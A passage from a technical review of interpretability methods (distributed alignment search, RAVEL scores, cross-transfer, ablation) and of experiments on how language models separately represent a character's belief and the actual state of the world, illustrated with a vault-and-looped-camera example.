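- *P*ᵀ(*h*ˢ − *h*ᵇ) = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−2.8) = −2
- *PP*ᵀ(*h*ˢ − *h*ᵇ) = −2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6)
- *h*′ = (−0.2, 1.4) + (−1.2, −1.6) = (−1.4, −0.2)

In the new state, *S* = 0.6 × (−1.4) + 0.8 × (−0.2) = −1 and *B* = −0.8 × (−1.4) + 0.6 × (−0.2) = +1. The vault is now empty, but the guard still believes the diamond is there.

The search has to find this direction from the losses. Suppose the network gives "0 g" the probability 1/(1 + e^(2*S*)) and "present" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−2*B*)). The exchange comes too late to affect *B*, so the correct answers after it are "0 g" and "present". The table shows the results for several choices of *P*.

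| What the exchange replaces | *S* after | *B* after | Loss on scale | Loss on report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the direction of *S*, (0.6, 0.8) | −1.00 | +1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| a mixture, (0.25, 0.97) | −1.41 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| the first number only | +1.24 | +0.68 | 2.56 | 0.23 |
| the second number only | −1.24 | −0.68 | 0.08 | 1.59 |
| the whole state | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

If the researcher trains on the scale alone, the search ends at the mixture, which is 22.5 degrees from the direction of *S* and has the lowest loss on the scale of any single direction. Because *B* also differs between these two scenes, tilting toward *B* pushes the scale's answer further, but it leaves the guard's report at fifty-fifty. A perfect score on the scale would therefore not show that the search had found the world variable. If the researcher adds the two losses, the minimum lies exactly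 on the direction of *S*.

### Choosing how much to exchange

DAS requires the number of dimensions to be chosen in advance. With too few, the exchange may carry over only part of the variable, and with too many, it may carry over other variables too. Trying every size would take 1,024 searches for a state of 1,024 numbers.

*Boundless DAS*, from Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, learns the size during a single search. It rotates the whole state into new coordinates and learns a boundary *b* along with the rotation. If the variable occupies the first coordinates, the exchange takes coordinate *i* from the source with a weight of about

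1/(1 + e^((*i* − *b*)/*β*))

and takes the rest of its value from the base. At first the temperature *β* is high and the boundary is soft, so gradient descent can move it. With *b* = 3.5 and *β* = 1, the third coordinate has weight 0.62 and the fourth 0.38. By the time *β* has fallen to 0.1, the weights are 0.993 and 0.007. For the test, Wu and colleagues round all weights to 0 or 1, which leaves an ordinary exchange of the first three coordinates. If the boundary shrinks to zero, the search has found nothing worth exchanging at that place.

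A *learned binary mask* also starts with soft weights and ends with a yes-or-no choice, but it doesn't rotate the state, so it can only choose among individual neurons. Each number in the state gets its own weight, and a penalty pushes most of the weights toward zero. In the two-number example, the mask could exchange the first number, the second or both. The last three rows of the table show that none of these exchanges changes the scale without also changing the report, so a researcher using a mask would wrongly conclude that the network cannot separate the two.

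Learned directions also did better in comparisons on language models. *MIB* found that DAS was the best method for locating causal variables, and that the features of sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a state as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, did no better than plain neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition using the same benchmark, found that methods with non-linear maps improved substantially on earlier results. That improvement is hard to interpret here because a flexible map can easily fit a wrong algorithm. Muratore and Mathis keep their maps linear for this reason.

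### Control and non-interference

A claim about the world variable has two parts: the exchange changes the scale, and it leaves the report unchanged wherever the causal model predicts no change. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that scores both parts. It tests language models with questions about entities that have several attributes, such as a city's continent, country and language. If the base is a question about which continent Paris is in and the source mentions Tokyo, exchanging the "continent" subspace should change the answer from Europe to Asia. If the base is a question about what language people in Paris speak, the same exchange should leave the answer as French.

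For a subspace *F* that supposedly holds attribute *A*, the scores are:

- Cause(*F*) = the share of exchanges after which a question about *A* gets the source's answer
- Iso(*F*) = the share of exchanges after which a question about another attribute keeps the base's answer, averaged over the other attributes
- Disentangle(*F*) = ½ [Cause(*F*) + Iso(*F*)]

An exchange that changed nothing would still average about 50%, because its cause score would be near 0 and its isolation score would be 1. On Llama2-7B, replacing the entire state scored 40.5% on unseen entities, lower than doing nothing, and ordinary DAS scored 56.5%. It makes sense to report both scores as well as the average, including in later uses of the benchmark such as *C²R* (2026), which judges sparse autoencoders by the average.

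Ordinary DAS trains only for the cause score. Exchanging the subspace it found for a city's continent also changed the time zone 62% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore added a loss for every answer that should stay the same, as we did for the report in the two-number example. This multi-task version raised the average to 60.1% on unseen entities, and from 57.3% to 65.6% on unseen sentence templates. Some pairs, such as country and language, still changed together under all five supervised methods. The network may not represent them separately at the places tested, and the same could be true of the facts and a person's belief.

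RAVEL's isolation score requires the other answers to stay the same, so we need to change it before using it for the vault. Under H1, exchanging *S* before the network computes *B* should change the guard's report on a live base, and counting that change as interference would penalize the true world variable. We should therefore take the label for each report from the causal model, using "stay the same" only where the causal model predicts no change, as on a looped base.

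### Cross-transfer

In *cross-transfer*, a researcher trains a subspace on one readout, rather than both, and measures how far it controls the other. Raw percentages are misleading here because exchanging almost anything may change some answers. In the mental-spaces study, Steele and colleagues found that exchanging a random single direction flipped the answer in 58% of cases, the same as a direction they had built by hand, while a learned direction flipped 88%.

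Their index corrects for this:

cross-transfer from A to B = (*r*ᴬᴮ − *f*) / (*r*ᴬᴬ − *f*)

Here *r*ᴬᴮ is how often exchanging the subspace trained on readout A flips readout B, and *r*ᴬᴬ is how often it flips readout A. The floor *f* is how often exchanging a random subspace of the same size, at the same layer and position, flips the answer. A value of 0 means the trained subspace controls B no more than a random subspace does, and 1 means it controls B as much as it controls A.

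Suppose a subspace trained on the scale flips the scale in 95% of pairs and the guard's report in 41%, with a floor of 35%. The cross-transfer is (0.41 − 0.35)/(0.95 − 0.35) = 0.10. The subspace has little influence over the report, since the floor accounts for 35 of the 41 percentage points. If the report flipped in 83% of pairs, the cross-transfer would be 0.80.

The floor must be estimated from many random subspaces because single draws vary widely. When Steele and colleagues added random directions to the state, three draws under identical conditions flipped between 2% and 57% of answers. The floor also varies by position. A companion study, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), found floors of 0 to 3% at the position of the attributed value. If the two readouts have different floors, each readout's rate must be compared with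 its own floor.

A low cross-transfer can also mean that nothing at this place moves the second readout much. To check, the researcher trains a second subspace there on the report. If that subspace flips only 50% of reports, the first subspace's 6 points above the floor are 40% of the achievable 15, and the 0.10 is no longer evidence that the first subspace doesn't affect the report. Training a subspace on each readout also lets the researcher measure transfer in the other direction, which can differ a lot. In one model, Steele and colleagues measured 0.47 from beliefs stated in the text to beliefs the model had to infer, and 0.89 in the other direction.

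The vault needs separate scores for live and looped bases. Under H1, a world variable should have high transfer to the report on live bases and almost none on looped ones. Averaging these scores could give the same middling number as a subspace that partly mixes the two variables in every scene.

### Choosing inputs and questions

Before searching, the researcher should check that the network answers all four kinds of scene correctly. Otherwise, a failed exchange may only mean that the network cannot do the task. Correct answers can also come from a shortcut. In the companion study, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 87% on questions about what an observer believed, but its accuracy depended heavily on which of two events came last in the text. Steele and colleagues therefore randomized the order and put both the believed and the true value in the text, so that copying the only color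 mentioned would not work. Without these controls, a researcher could mistake a subspace that encodes "the last color mentioned" for a belief variable.

**Sources that differ from the base in one variable** keep the researcher from mistaking a mixture for the world variable. In the two-number example, the search went wrong because *S* and *B* both changed between base and source. If the base is instead a diamond with a looped feed and the source is an empty vault with a looped feed, only *S* differs, and the loss on the scale alone is lowest exactly on the direction of *S*. To vary *B* alone, the researcher can keep the vault empty and switch the feed from live to looped. The final test should still pair live scenes with looped ones, since only those pairs exposed the false claim about *B* in the guard's reports.

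The method uses both looped and live scenes. With live scenes alone, a subspace that holds only the facts could be mistaken for one that holds the guard's belief. *Bucketing the Good Apples* gives a close parallel in a small language model trained to compute "(*a* and *b*) or *c*". One subspace appeared to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of 78%, but it worked almost entirely on inputs where "*a* and *b*" was false, so that the answer was just *c*. The guard's belief has the same form, and in live scenes it is just *S*. Looped scenes alone would not be enough either, because they cannot separate H1 from H2.

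The researcher should search several layers and positions, because a search in one place can miss a variable that is somewhere else, or make two variables look inseparable when the network separates them later. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the isolation score for a city's country rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Wu and colleagues searched seven layers at many positions, including one before the number the model had to judge, where no answer could yet exist. Success there would have revealed a fault in the method. Searching this widely takes a lot of computation, and *HyperDAS* (2025) trains a second network to automate part of the search. It also inflates results, because the best of many scores is partly luck. The researcher should therefore choose the place on one set of pairs, report the score on another, and choose the best place for the random subspaces in the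 same way.

Using different answer words for the two readouts helps rule out a general bias toward one word. If both questions take "yes" or "no", a subspace that merely makes the network more likely to output "no" will change both answers, and the researcher may conclude that the network derives the guard's belief from the facts. Such a bias is less likely to explain both changes when the scale's answers are weights and the guard's are "present" and "missing". Changing the words within one readout is another check. Wu and colleagues trained a subspace on questions answered "yes" or "no", then tested it on the same questions answered "True" or "False". The best accuracy barely changed, but accuracy fell in the last layers at the final position, where the model was already preparing to output particular words.

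The words can also show what kind of information an exchange carries. In the companion study, the base gave one color as believed and another as real, and the source mentioned a third. The answer would become the third color if the exchange carried a color, but would switch between the base's two colors if it carried an instruction about which perspective to use. With the same colors in both inputs, it would have been impossible to tell these explanations apart.

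**Held-out templates.** Testing with new names in familiar sentences can't rule out that the subspace responds to the wording. The researcher could then mistake a detector for the phrase "looped footage" for a belief variable. RAVEL has one test with new entities in known templates and another with known entities in new templates. For the vault, some test scenes should describe the deception in words that never appeared in training, for example by having someone place a photograph in front of the lens, and some should replace the guard and the diamond with other people and objects.

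### Removing the subspace

An exchange shows that a subspace can change an answer. It doesn't show that the network relies on the subspace when nobody interferes, because the exchange may have put the state into a combination that natural inputs never produce. *Ablation* is a useful second test. The researcher runs a single input, with no source, and removes the subspace's contribution:

*h*′ = *h* − *PP*ᵀ*h*

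In the two-number example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the base state (−0.2, 1.4) leaves (−0.8, 0.6). *S* is now 0 and *B* is still +1. The network gives "200 g" and "0 g" equal probability, and still gives "present" a probability of 88%. It needs this direction to predict the scale's reading but not to predict the guard's report.

Steele and colleagues applied this test to what they call *routers*, subspaces at the position of the question that select whether the model answers with the believed or the real value. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the router for belief questions lowered accuracy on those questions from 95.6% to 0, and removing the router for reality questions lowered accuracy on those from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size, or the router from the wrong position, changed accuracy by less than one point. Removing the correct router moved answers toward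 the competing value, so the model hadn't simply stopped working.

The interpretation is less clear when an exchange changes the answer but removal doesn't. The network may have a second copy of the variable that is enough on its own, or the exchange may have switched on a computation that the network doesn't normally use. A large effect from removal can also be hard to interpret, because removal sets the coordinates to zero, which may be an unusual value for them. A milder test replaces them with their average over many inputs. If that has the same effect, the unusual value is a less likely explanation.

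## Experiments on belief and reality in language models

Early experiments on belief in language models shifted the model's internal state along a direction found with a probe. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with stories from BigToM, a benchmark that Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 write 200 scenarios and made 25 versions of each, for 5,000 test items.

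Zhu and colleagues paired each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". They labeled each statement for whether it was true and whether the story's character, Noor in this example, would believe it. They fitted linear probes to the attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step, of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true, but only probes on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted the character's belief, with over 80% accuracy.

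To test whether the model uses this information, they added a probe direction to the output of the best heads while the model answered questions about the character's belief. The most effective direction pointed toward "true for Noor, false in fact". Adding this direction raised accuracy from 33% to 66% on false-belief stories but lowered accuracy from 95% to 85% on true-belief stories. Random directions had almost no effect.

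Part of this pattern can be explained without assuming that the model computed anything about Noor. The right answer in a false-belief story is the milk that is no longer in the pitcher, and in a true-belief story it is the milk that is there now. Pushing the model away from the actual contents would therefore help with false-belief stories and hurt with true-belief ones. This may explain most of the effect in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, the other model they steered. Its accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false-belief stories and fell from 73% to 63% on true-belief ones, but the share of scenarios in which it got both versions right barely moved, from 37% to 38%. In Mistral that share rose from 31% to 58%, so the steering there did more than push the model away from the actual contents.

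The steering tests included no question about what was actually in the pitcher, so we can't tell whether steering also changed the model's answer about the facts. Steering also adds the same direction to every input, so it shows less than an exchange does about the value a state carries on a particular input.

### Looking back at the story

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used exchanges to test a complete algorithm for answering questions about belief. Changing one sentence in a BigToM story can make the rest incoherent, so they wrote a simpler set of stories called CausalToM. In a typical one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer and Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds, and it should answer "unknown" if that person has no way of knowing. Most of the models they tried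 were unreliable at this, but Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered over 90% of the questions correctly, and they used it for the main experiments. Each test used 80 pairs of stories that the model answered correctly.

The proposed algorithm relies on *ordering IDs*, which are internal labels that mark a character, container or drink as the first or second of its kind. The model stores one copy of a label, the *address*, next to a piece of information, the *payload*. It carries another copy, the *pointer*, to a later position where it may need that information. Attention then finds the address that matches the pointer and fetches the payload. Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*.

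For the question "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", the algorithm has five steps, which they located in the following layers:

1. The model labels Bob as the first character, the bottle as the first container and beer as the first drink. In layers 20 to 34, the labels for the character and the container are at their own words.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the position of the word "beer" holds copies of the labels for Bob and the bottle, as well as beer's own label.
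3. The question names Bob and the bottle. By layer 34, the model has carried copies of their labels to the last position in the text.
4. In the *binding lookback*, attention from the last position finds the drink whose stored labels match and fetches that drink's label. From layer 34 to layer 52, the last position holds "first drink" but not yet "beer".
5. In the *answer lookback*, between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this label to fetch the word itself, and the model answers "beer".

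The most informative experiment tests the last two steps. The right answer in the base story is coffee, the second drink mentioned. The source story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks. Its right answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. Prakash and colleagues copied the state at the last position from the source run into the base run, one layer at a time. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the state already contained the drink. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories and doesn't appear in the source story.

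This is stronger evidence than an exchange that makes the model give the source's answer. A copied state can produce the source's answer simply because it contains the finished answer. Many different algorithms would pass that test, so we learn little from the experiment about how the model arrived at the answer. Here the model could not have copied "beer" from the source run, because the word wasn't there. The copied state must have supplied something like "the first drink", which the remaining layers then looked up in the base story. The algorithm had predicted this answer, but a researcher checking only for the source's answer would have counted it as a failure.

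The base story mentions only two drinks, so an exchange that merely suppressed "coffee" could also produce "beer". One check would be to use a source story whose answer also comes second, since copying its label should leave "coffee" unchanged. Prakash and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on a version with three characters, three containers and three drinks, where suppressing the model's answer would leave two possible drinks. They found the same binding and answer lookbacks.

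They tested the earlier steps in a similar way. To test the labels stored at the drinks, they reversed the order of the base story's two sentences, then copied the states at "beer" and "coffee" from that version to the same words in the original. This kept the words the same but switched their labels. The model then answered with the other drink, most reliably when the states were copied in layers 33 to 38.

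The effect of exchanging the labels at the characters and containers depended on whether the researchers held the states at the drinks fixed. When they did, the model switched to the other drink. When they let those states update, the exchange no longer switched the answer reliably. The algorithm predicts both results. In the second case, the address and the pointer change together, so they still match.

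Some stories also include a sentence about whether one character can see what the other does, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." For these stories, Prakash and colleagues proposed a third step, the *visibility lookback*. In the base story the character could not see the other's actions, and in the source story he could, so copying states from the source to the base should change the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Copying the states at the visibility sentence worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying the states at the question and answer worked after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, the answer changed only when both sets of states were copied.

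A lookback explains the gap, because a new address doesn't match an old pointer. A researcher who searched those layers one position at a time would have wrongly concluded that the information wasn't there. Prakash and colleagues suspect that this lookback fetches the label of the character being watched, but stories with two characters aren't enough to confirm this.

The evidence from other models and datasets is more limited. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results, but the researchers exchanged only whole states in these models and did not look for subspaces. On BigToM, the pointer and payload of the answer lookback appeared in Llama-3-70B-Instruct at nearly the same layers as before, but in quite different subspaces. A subspace learned on one set of stories may therefore fail on another, even if the model uses the same algorithm for both.

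Prakash and colleagues' prompts ask only about beliefs, and the study wasn't designed to separate belief from fact. In the CausalToM stories they print, someone fills each container once and nobody changes the contents afterwards, so a character is either right about the contents or has no belief about them. The model could use the same five steps to answer "What does the bottle contain?", and without a physical readout we can't say which of the four swap results any of these components would give.

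The lookbacks affect where a researcher should look for a belief variable. In both H1 and H2, the guard's belief has a value whether or not anyone asks about it. But a model that relies on lookbacks may not compute the belief until it reads the question. A researcher who searches the model's representation of the story might find only the labels and facts from which the model will later compute the belief.

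### A shared slot for both colors

Steele and colleagues gave language models texts that state both a person's belief and the reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes one of three sentences: "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or "The cup is". The correct completions are "blue" for the first and "red" for the second. Models usually complete the third with "red" as well, and the three main models did so in 75% to 100% of cases.

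The two-color and random-sentence-order controls greatly affect the scores. On a harder task about what one person thinks another believes, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 94% when the text mentioned only one color and 28% when it mentioned two, below the 50% expected from guessing between them.

The three main models are Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B, none of them tuned to follow instructions. Without help, such models tended to repeat the most recent color when asked about reality. Steele and colleagues therefore put a few solved examples before each test, using different verbs and sentence patterns so that the model couldn't copy a rule from them. With these examples, the models scored 90% to 98% on belief questions and 97% to 100% on reality questions.

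Steele and colleagues then used DAS to find a subspace that controls the color the model gives for Anna's belief. The same subspace controlled the answer about the real cup. Transfer from belief to reality was 0.95 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.89 in Mistral and 0.87 in OLMo-2, with 96 test items per measurement. Transfer from reality to belief was similarly high. They call this subspace a *value slot* because it holds a color without marking whether the color is believed or real.

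The result held up well when they varied the setup. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was between 0.80 and 0.97 at five layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the network. In the 14-billion-parameter model, transfer was 0.94 when they replaced colors with materials, and it ranged from 0.89 to 0.96 across five samples of test texts.

The model can't keep both colors in quite the same place, although the word "slot" may suggest that it does, because the text gives two colors and a subspace at one position holds only one value at a time. The two answers share a format, since the same directions represent the believed color and the real one. So the transfer doesn't show that the model derives one color from the other.

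It also doesn't show that the state at a color word lacks information about perspective. Steele and colleagues trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to tell color words in belief clauses from color words in reality clauses. Its accuracy was 100% in layers 1 to 28 and near chance when they shuffled the labels. The probe may only be detecting nearby words such as "believes", since attention can carry information about them to the color word from the first layer onward.

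Whatever information the probe detects lies outside the subspace that controls the color, since that subspace works equally well for both questions. The experiment doesn't show whether anything else in the model uses this information.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

In the text about the cup, the model is told what Anna believes, which Steele and colleagues call an *asserted* belief. A *derived* belief is one the model has to work out from what a person saw. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it, so Carol thinks the cup is blue. The guard's belief in the vault example is also derived, because it depends on what the monitor shows him.

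In models without instruction tuning, a subspace trained on asserted beliefs controlled derived beliefs almost as well as asserted ones, and vice versa, with cross-transfer ranging from 0.74 to 0.97. The figure of 0.47 mentioned earlier came from an instruction-tuned Qwen model.

The subspaces overlap less than you would expect from these figures. Each has eight dimensions, but the three closest pairs of directions are still 54 to 58 degrees apart, and the other five pairs are almost at right angles. Two subspaces can therefore control the same answers even though most of their directions differ.

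Asserted and derived beliefs also depend on different parts of the text. When the researchers changed which painter Carol sees, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases, and two other models did so about as often. When they added a sentence about what someone sees to a text with an asserted belief, Qwen gave the same answer in every case and Mistral did in 95%. The researchers changed the text rather than the model's internal state, so the results show that the model uses visibility but not where inside the model it does so. Steele and colleagues attribute this step to a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues found, but they haven't located it in the models they studied.

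The researchers also tested texts in which a later event conflicts with a character's stated belief about an object's color. When the character saw someone repaint the object, GPT-4o mini reported the new color as the character's belief in 91% of 80 cases. When the character didn't see it, the model kept the stated color in 84%. These results are evidence only about the model's behavior, since the researchers had no access to its internal state.

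None of these tests can distinguish H1 from H2. Doing so would require exchanging the real color in a scene where the person has a clear view. In the two-color texts, Anna's belief is stated outright and contradicts the facts, so both algorithms predict that her belief would stay the same if the real color were exchanged.

### Routers that choose the perspective

The models answer both questions correctly, so they must select the right color somewhere. Steele and colleagues found this selection at the last position of the question, in subspaces they call routers. To find the belief router, they used a source text that states a belief about a different object and color, such as that someone thinks a hat is green. They copied a subspace from the last position of that text into a question about the cup that the model would normally answer with "red".

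With these three colors, an answer of "green" would mean that the subspace carries a color, and "blue" would mean that it carries an instruction about perspective. Each of the three main models answered with the believed color rather than the source's color in all 90 test items. The reality router had the opposite effect, changing the answer from the believed color to the real one in every case.

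As with "beer" in the CausalToM experiment, the new answer is neither the base's original answer nor the source's. The same alternative explanation could apply, because a model that stops answering "red" has only one other color in the text to give. Steele and colleagues have a good control for this, which uses each router for the other's task. If any disturbance at this position were enough to produce the new answer, the two routers should be interchangeable, but the swapped routers recovered at most 16% of the effect in Qwen2.5-14B and 1% or less in Mistral and OLMo-2.

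They counted the two routers as separate if this figure stayed below 30%. They chose that threshold after the first Qwen experiments but before the Mistral and OLMo-2 ones, so only the Mistral and OLMo-2 results are a real test of it. Those results are so far below 30% that the exact threshold hardly matters. The Qwen results are less clear-cut, with a highest reported figure of 28%. The routers are also close to perpendicular, with their nearest directions 74 to 79 degrees apart.

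The removal experiment described earlier shows that OLMo-2 uses its routers in normal operation. Removing Qwen2.5-7B's routers had much the same effect, reducing accuracy from 60% to 0% on belief questions and from 77% to 2% on reality questions. Qwen's starting scores are low, so OLMo-2 provides the better evidence.

The belief router seems to respond to more than one verb. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only model used in this test, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

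### The four possible results

In these experiments, the answer about the cup substitutes for the physical readout, and the answer about Anna is the report readout. The table shows how each exchange affects the two answers. "Expected to stay" marks what should happen if a router only selects a perspective.

| Exchanged part | Answer about the cup | Answer about Anna | Where the new color comes from |
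|---|---|---|---|
| value slot | changes | changes | the source text |
| belief router | changes | expected to stay | Anna's belief in the base text |
| reality router | expected to stay | changes | the facts in the base text |

Changing the value slot changes both the answer about reality and the answer about Anna's belief. This result doesn't fit the explanation that the model derives the belief from a world variable, because the text says outright that Anna is wrong about the cup, so changing the facts shouldn't change what she thinks. It doesn't fit well with a subspace that mixes a world variable and a belief variable either, because the same directions can carry either color. A researcher who looked only at the slot would find no separation between belief and reality.

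The routers are easier to mislabel. Copying in the belief router changes the answer about the cup and should leave the answer about Anna unchanged, as we would expect from a world variable. The reality router gives the result we would expect from a belief variable. Someone who recorded only which answers changed would therefore swap the two labels.

The last column of the table prevents this mistake. Exchanging a world variable should bring in the facts of the source text, so the cup should become green. The belief router only selects a color that was already in the base text. It therefore helps to record what each answer changes to as well as whether it changes. In the vault example, the weight on the scale should match the source's vault, so the experimenter needs sources with weights that don't appear in the base.

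The entries marked "expected to stay" are the least certain part of the table. Steele and colleagues tested one of them by copying the belief router into questions that were already about belief, where the copying should have made no difference. It partly disrupted the Qwen models' answers, which the researchers attribute to the source texts putting the model into a slightly unusual state for such questions. Mistral kept the right answer in 67% of cases, compared with 63% for a random subspace, so the test provides little evidence about the router itself.

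Qwen2.5-7B passed a stricter version of the analysis, which includes this check, with only three of five random seeds. The evidence that the routers can switch the perspective is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they change nothing else.

### Separate heads and nested beliefs

Two later papers examine related questions with different methods. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs interpretability experiments, including some on belief in the small language model Pythia-1B. In the prompts for these experiments, someone has a false belief about a fact that the model probably learned in training. For example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model's task is to give either the final's actual location or the location James believes.

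The system found separate attention heads for questions about what the person believes and questions about the facts. Switching off one head lowered accuracy on beliefs from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts stayed at 71%. Switching off three other heads lowered accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

This finding may be compatible with the shared value slot, although the two seem to contrast. Switching off a head doesn't show whether it stores a value or helps select one, so these heads could be routers. More simply, the belief head could be copying whatever answer the prompt mentions, since the prompt mentions only the believed one. The two-color texts rule out that explanation.

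*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied the larger models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. Its questions stack several beliefs, as in "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" In the stories, each person added to the question makes a different event relevant. When the question included four people, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's would have been correct for a shorter question, such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?"

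To find the source of these errors, the researchers prevented the model from attending to one paragraph at a time. When the model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that settles the full question cut the probability of its answer by a factor of more than 100,000. When it had answered a shorter question by mistake, hiding that paragraph had little effect. Hiding the paragraph that settles the shorter question had the largest effect in 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen.

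So the model had retrieved a belief that the story supports, but from the wrong perspective. We would expect errors like this if storing values and choosing a perspective are separate steps. However, You and colleagues didn't look for a slot or a router, so their results don't confirm that these larger models have them.

Steele and colleagues have preliminary results on nested beliefs, each from a single smaller model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on simple beliefs controlled answers about nested beliefs with a cross-transfer of 0.90, and cross-transfer in the other direction was 1.00. In Qwen2.5-14B, simple and nested beliefs had separate routers, and neither could replace the other.

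### What "reality" means in these texts

All the experiments on the slot and the routers used models with 7 or 14 billion parameters and a few sentence patterns. The test items used new combinations of names, objects and colors, but mostly in familiar patterns. At 7 billion parameters, the results also depended on the sample of texts. Qwen2.5-7B reached the required accuracy on both questions in only one of five samples, although the cross-transfer stayed between 0.81 and 0.92 in all five.

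Both questions have colors as answers, which makes the high cross-transfer harder to interpret. A subspace close to the output might control which color word the model is about to say, so it would work for any question answered with a color. This is less likely to be the full explanation because the transfer occurs at a quarter of the network's depth. A stronger test would use different answer words for the two questions, as in the vault example.

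A more basic limitation is that the text states what is real. To complete "In fact the cup is", the model only has to find the clause that begins with "In reality" and repeat its color. The same method would work if the two clauses described the beliefs of two different people. The reality router may select a clause by its label, without the model treating that clause as a description of the world from which other things follow.

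A world variable in the vault sense must also control predictions about physical effects. When the model's estimate of the diamond's location changes, its predictions about the scale and the light beam should change too, even if the text never mentions either result. None of the questions in these experiments is about an effect of the cup's color.

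## Experiments that read out a consequence

Steele and colleagues ran one test that includes a question about what follows from an object's color. The text states the color and gives a sorting rule: blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben. The model must then say either what color the object is or who gets it. Qwen2.5-3B applied the rule correctly every time.

### A stated color and a rule that depends on it

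The researchers used DAS to train one subspace on the stated color and another on the recipient, then tested each on both questions. The table gives the share of answers that each exchange flipped.

| Model | Subspace trained on | Stated color | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | stated color | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Falcon3-3B | stated color | 1.00 | 0.49 |
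| Falcon3-3B | recipient | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Steele and colleagues conclude that the model reports one value and reasons with another. The Qwen figures come from a single random seed with 240 test items, so the claim depends heavily on Falcon3, where the separation is much less clear. A third model, Pythia-2.8B, named the right recipient at about the rate expected by chance. Since it didn't apply the rule, the test can't show how it would have used the color.

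The choice of layer may explain the Qwen result more simply. Steele and colleagues exchanged the subspace at layer 34 of 36, but they found that the attention heads that write the color into the output are in layers 31 to 33, so the state at layer 34 may already contain the answer word. A subspace trained on the color there could be little more than the direction that makes "red" more likely than "blue" as the next word. Exchanging it would have no effect when the model is about to answer "Anna" or "Ben", which would explain the 0.00 without assuming that the model keeps a separate value for reasoning.

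The paper is unclear about where the exchange was made. Its methods section describes exchanges at the word for the object, but its discussion of this result mentions the color word. If the exchange were at a word before the answering position, the model would have only the last two layers to carry the new color to that position. A flip rate of 1.00 would then be hard to explain, so the exchange was probably at the answering position.

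In Falcon3, the exchange took place at layer 13 of 22, well before the heads in layers 19 to 21 that write the answer. Exchanging the color subspace also flipped the recipient in 49% of cases. This doesn't show that the recipient follows the color, because an exchange that made the choice between the only two names random would also flip about half the answers.

The smaller cross-effects are also hard to interpret, because Steele and colleagues don't report a random-subspace baseline for these figures. In another of their tests on the same models, random eight-dimensional subspaces flipped 28% to 38% of the color answers. If the baseline is similar here, the recipient subspaces may have no real influence on the stated color.

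They also point to the angle between the two subspaces, which has a mean cosine of 0.11 in Qwen (about 84 degrees) and 0.17 in Falcon3 (about 80 degrees). But two small subspaces chosen at random in a state with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and the subspaces for stated and inferred beliefs had mostly perpendicular directions even though each controlled the other's answers.

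A model that works out both answers from one color variable would also give the Qwen result if the exchange came after it had applied the sorting rule. To look for such a variable, we would train the color subspace at every layer and check whether it also controls the recipient at an earlier layer. If it does, the sorting rule predicts that exchanging blue for green should change the stated color but leave the object with Anna, while exchanging blue for red should change both answers.

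The test includes neither of the readouts we need, a physical consequence or a person's report. The stated color is the model's own answer about the object, and nobody in the text believes or reports anything. The recipient depends on a rule in the text that could just as easily be reversed, so it isn't a physical consequence. The test still suggests a risk for the vault experiment, where a subspace that controls what a model says about the diamond may have no effect on its prediction for the scale.

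### Editing a game board

Experiments on board games had already shown that an edit can change predictions that follow from the edited state. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on transcripts of Othello, in which players place black and white discs and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The transcripts list only the squares played, without the rules or a picture of the board. After the network was trained on random legal games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

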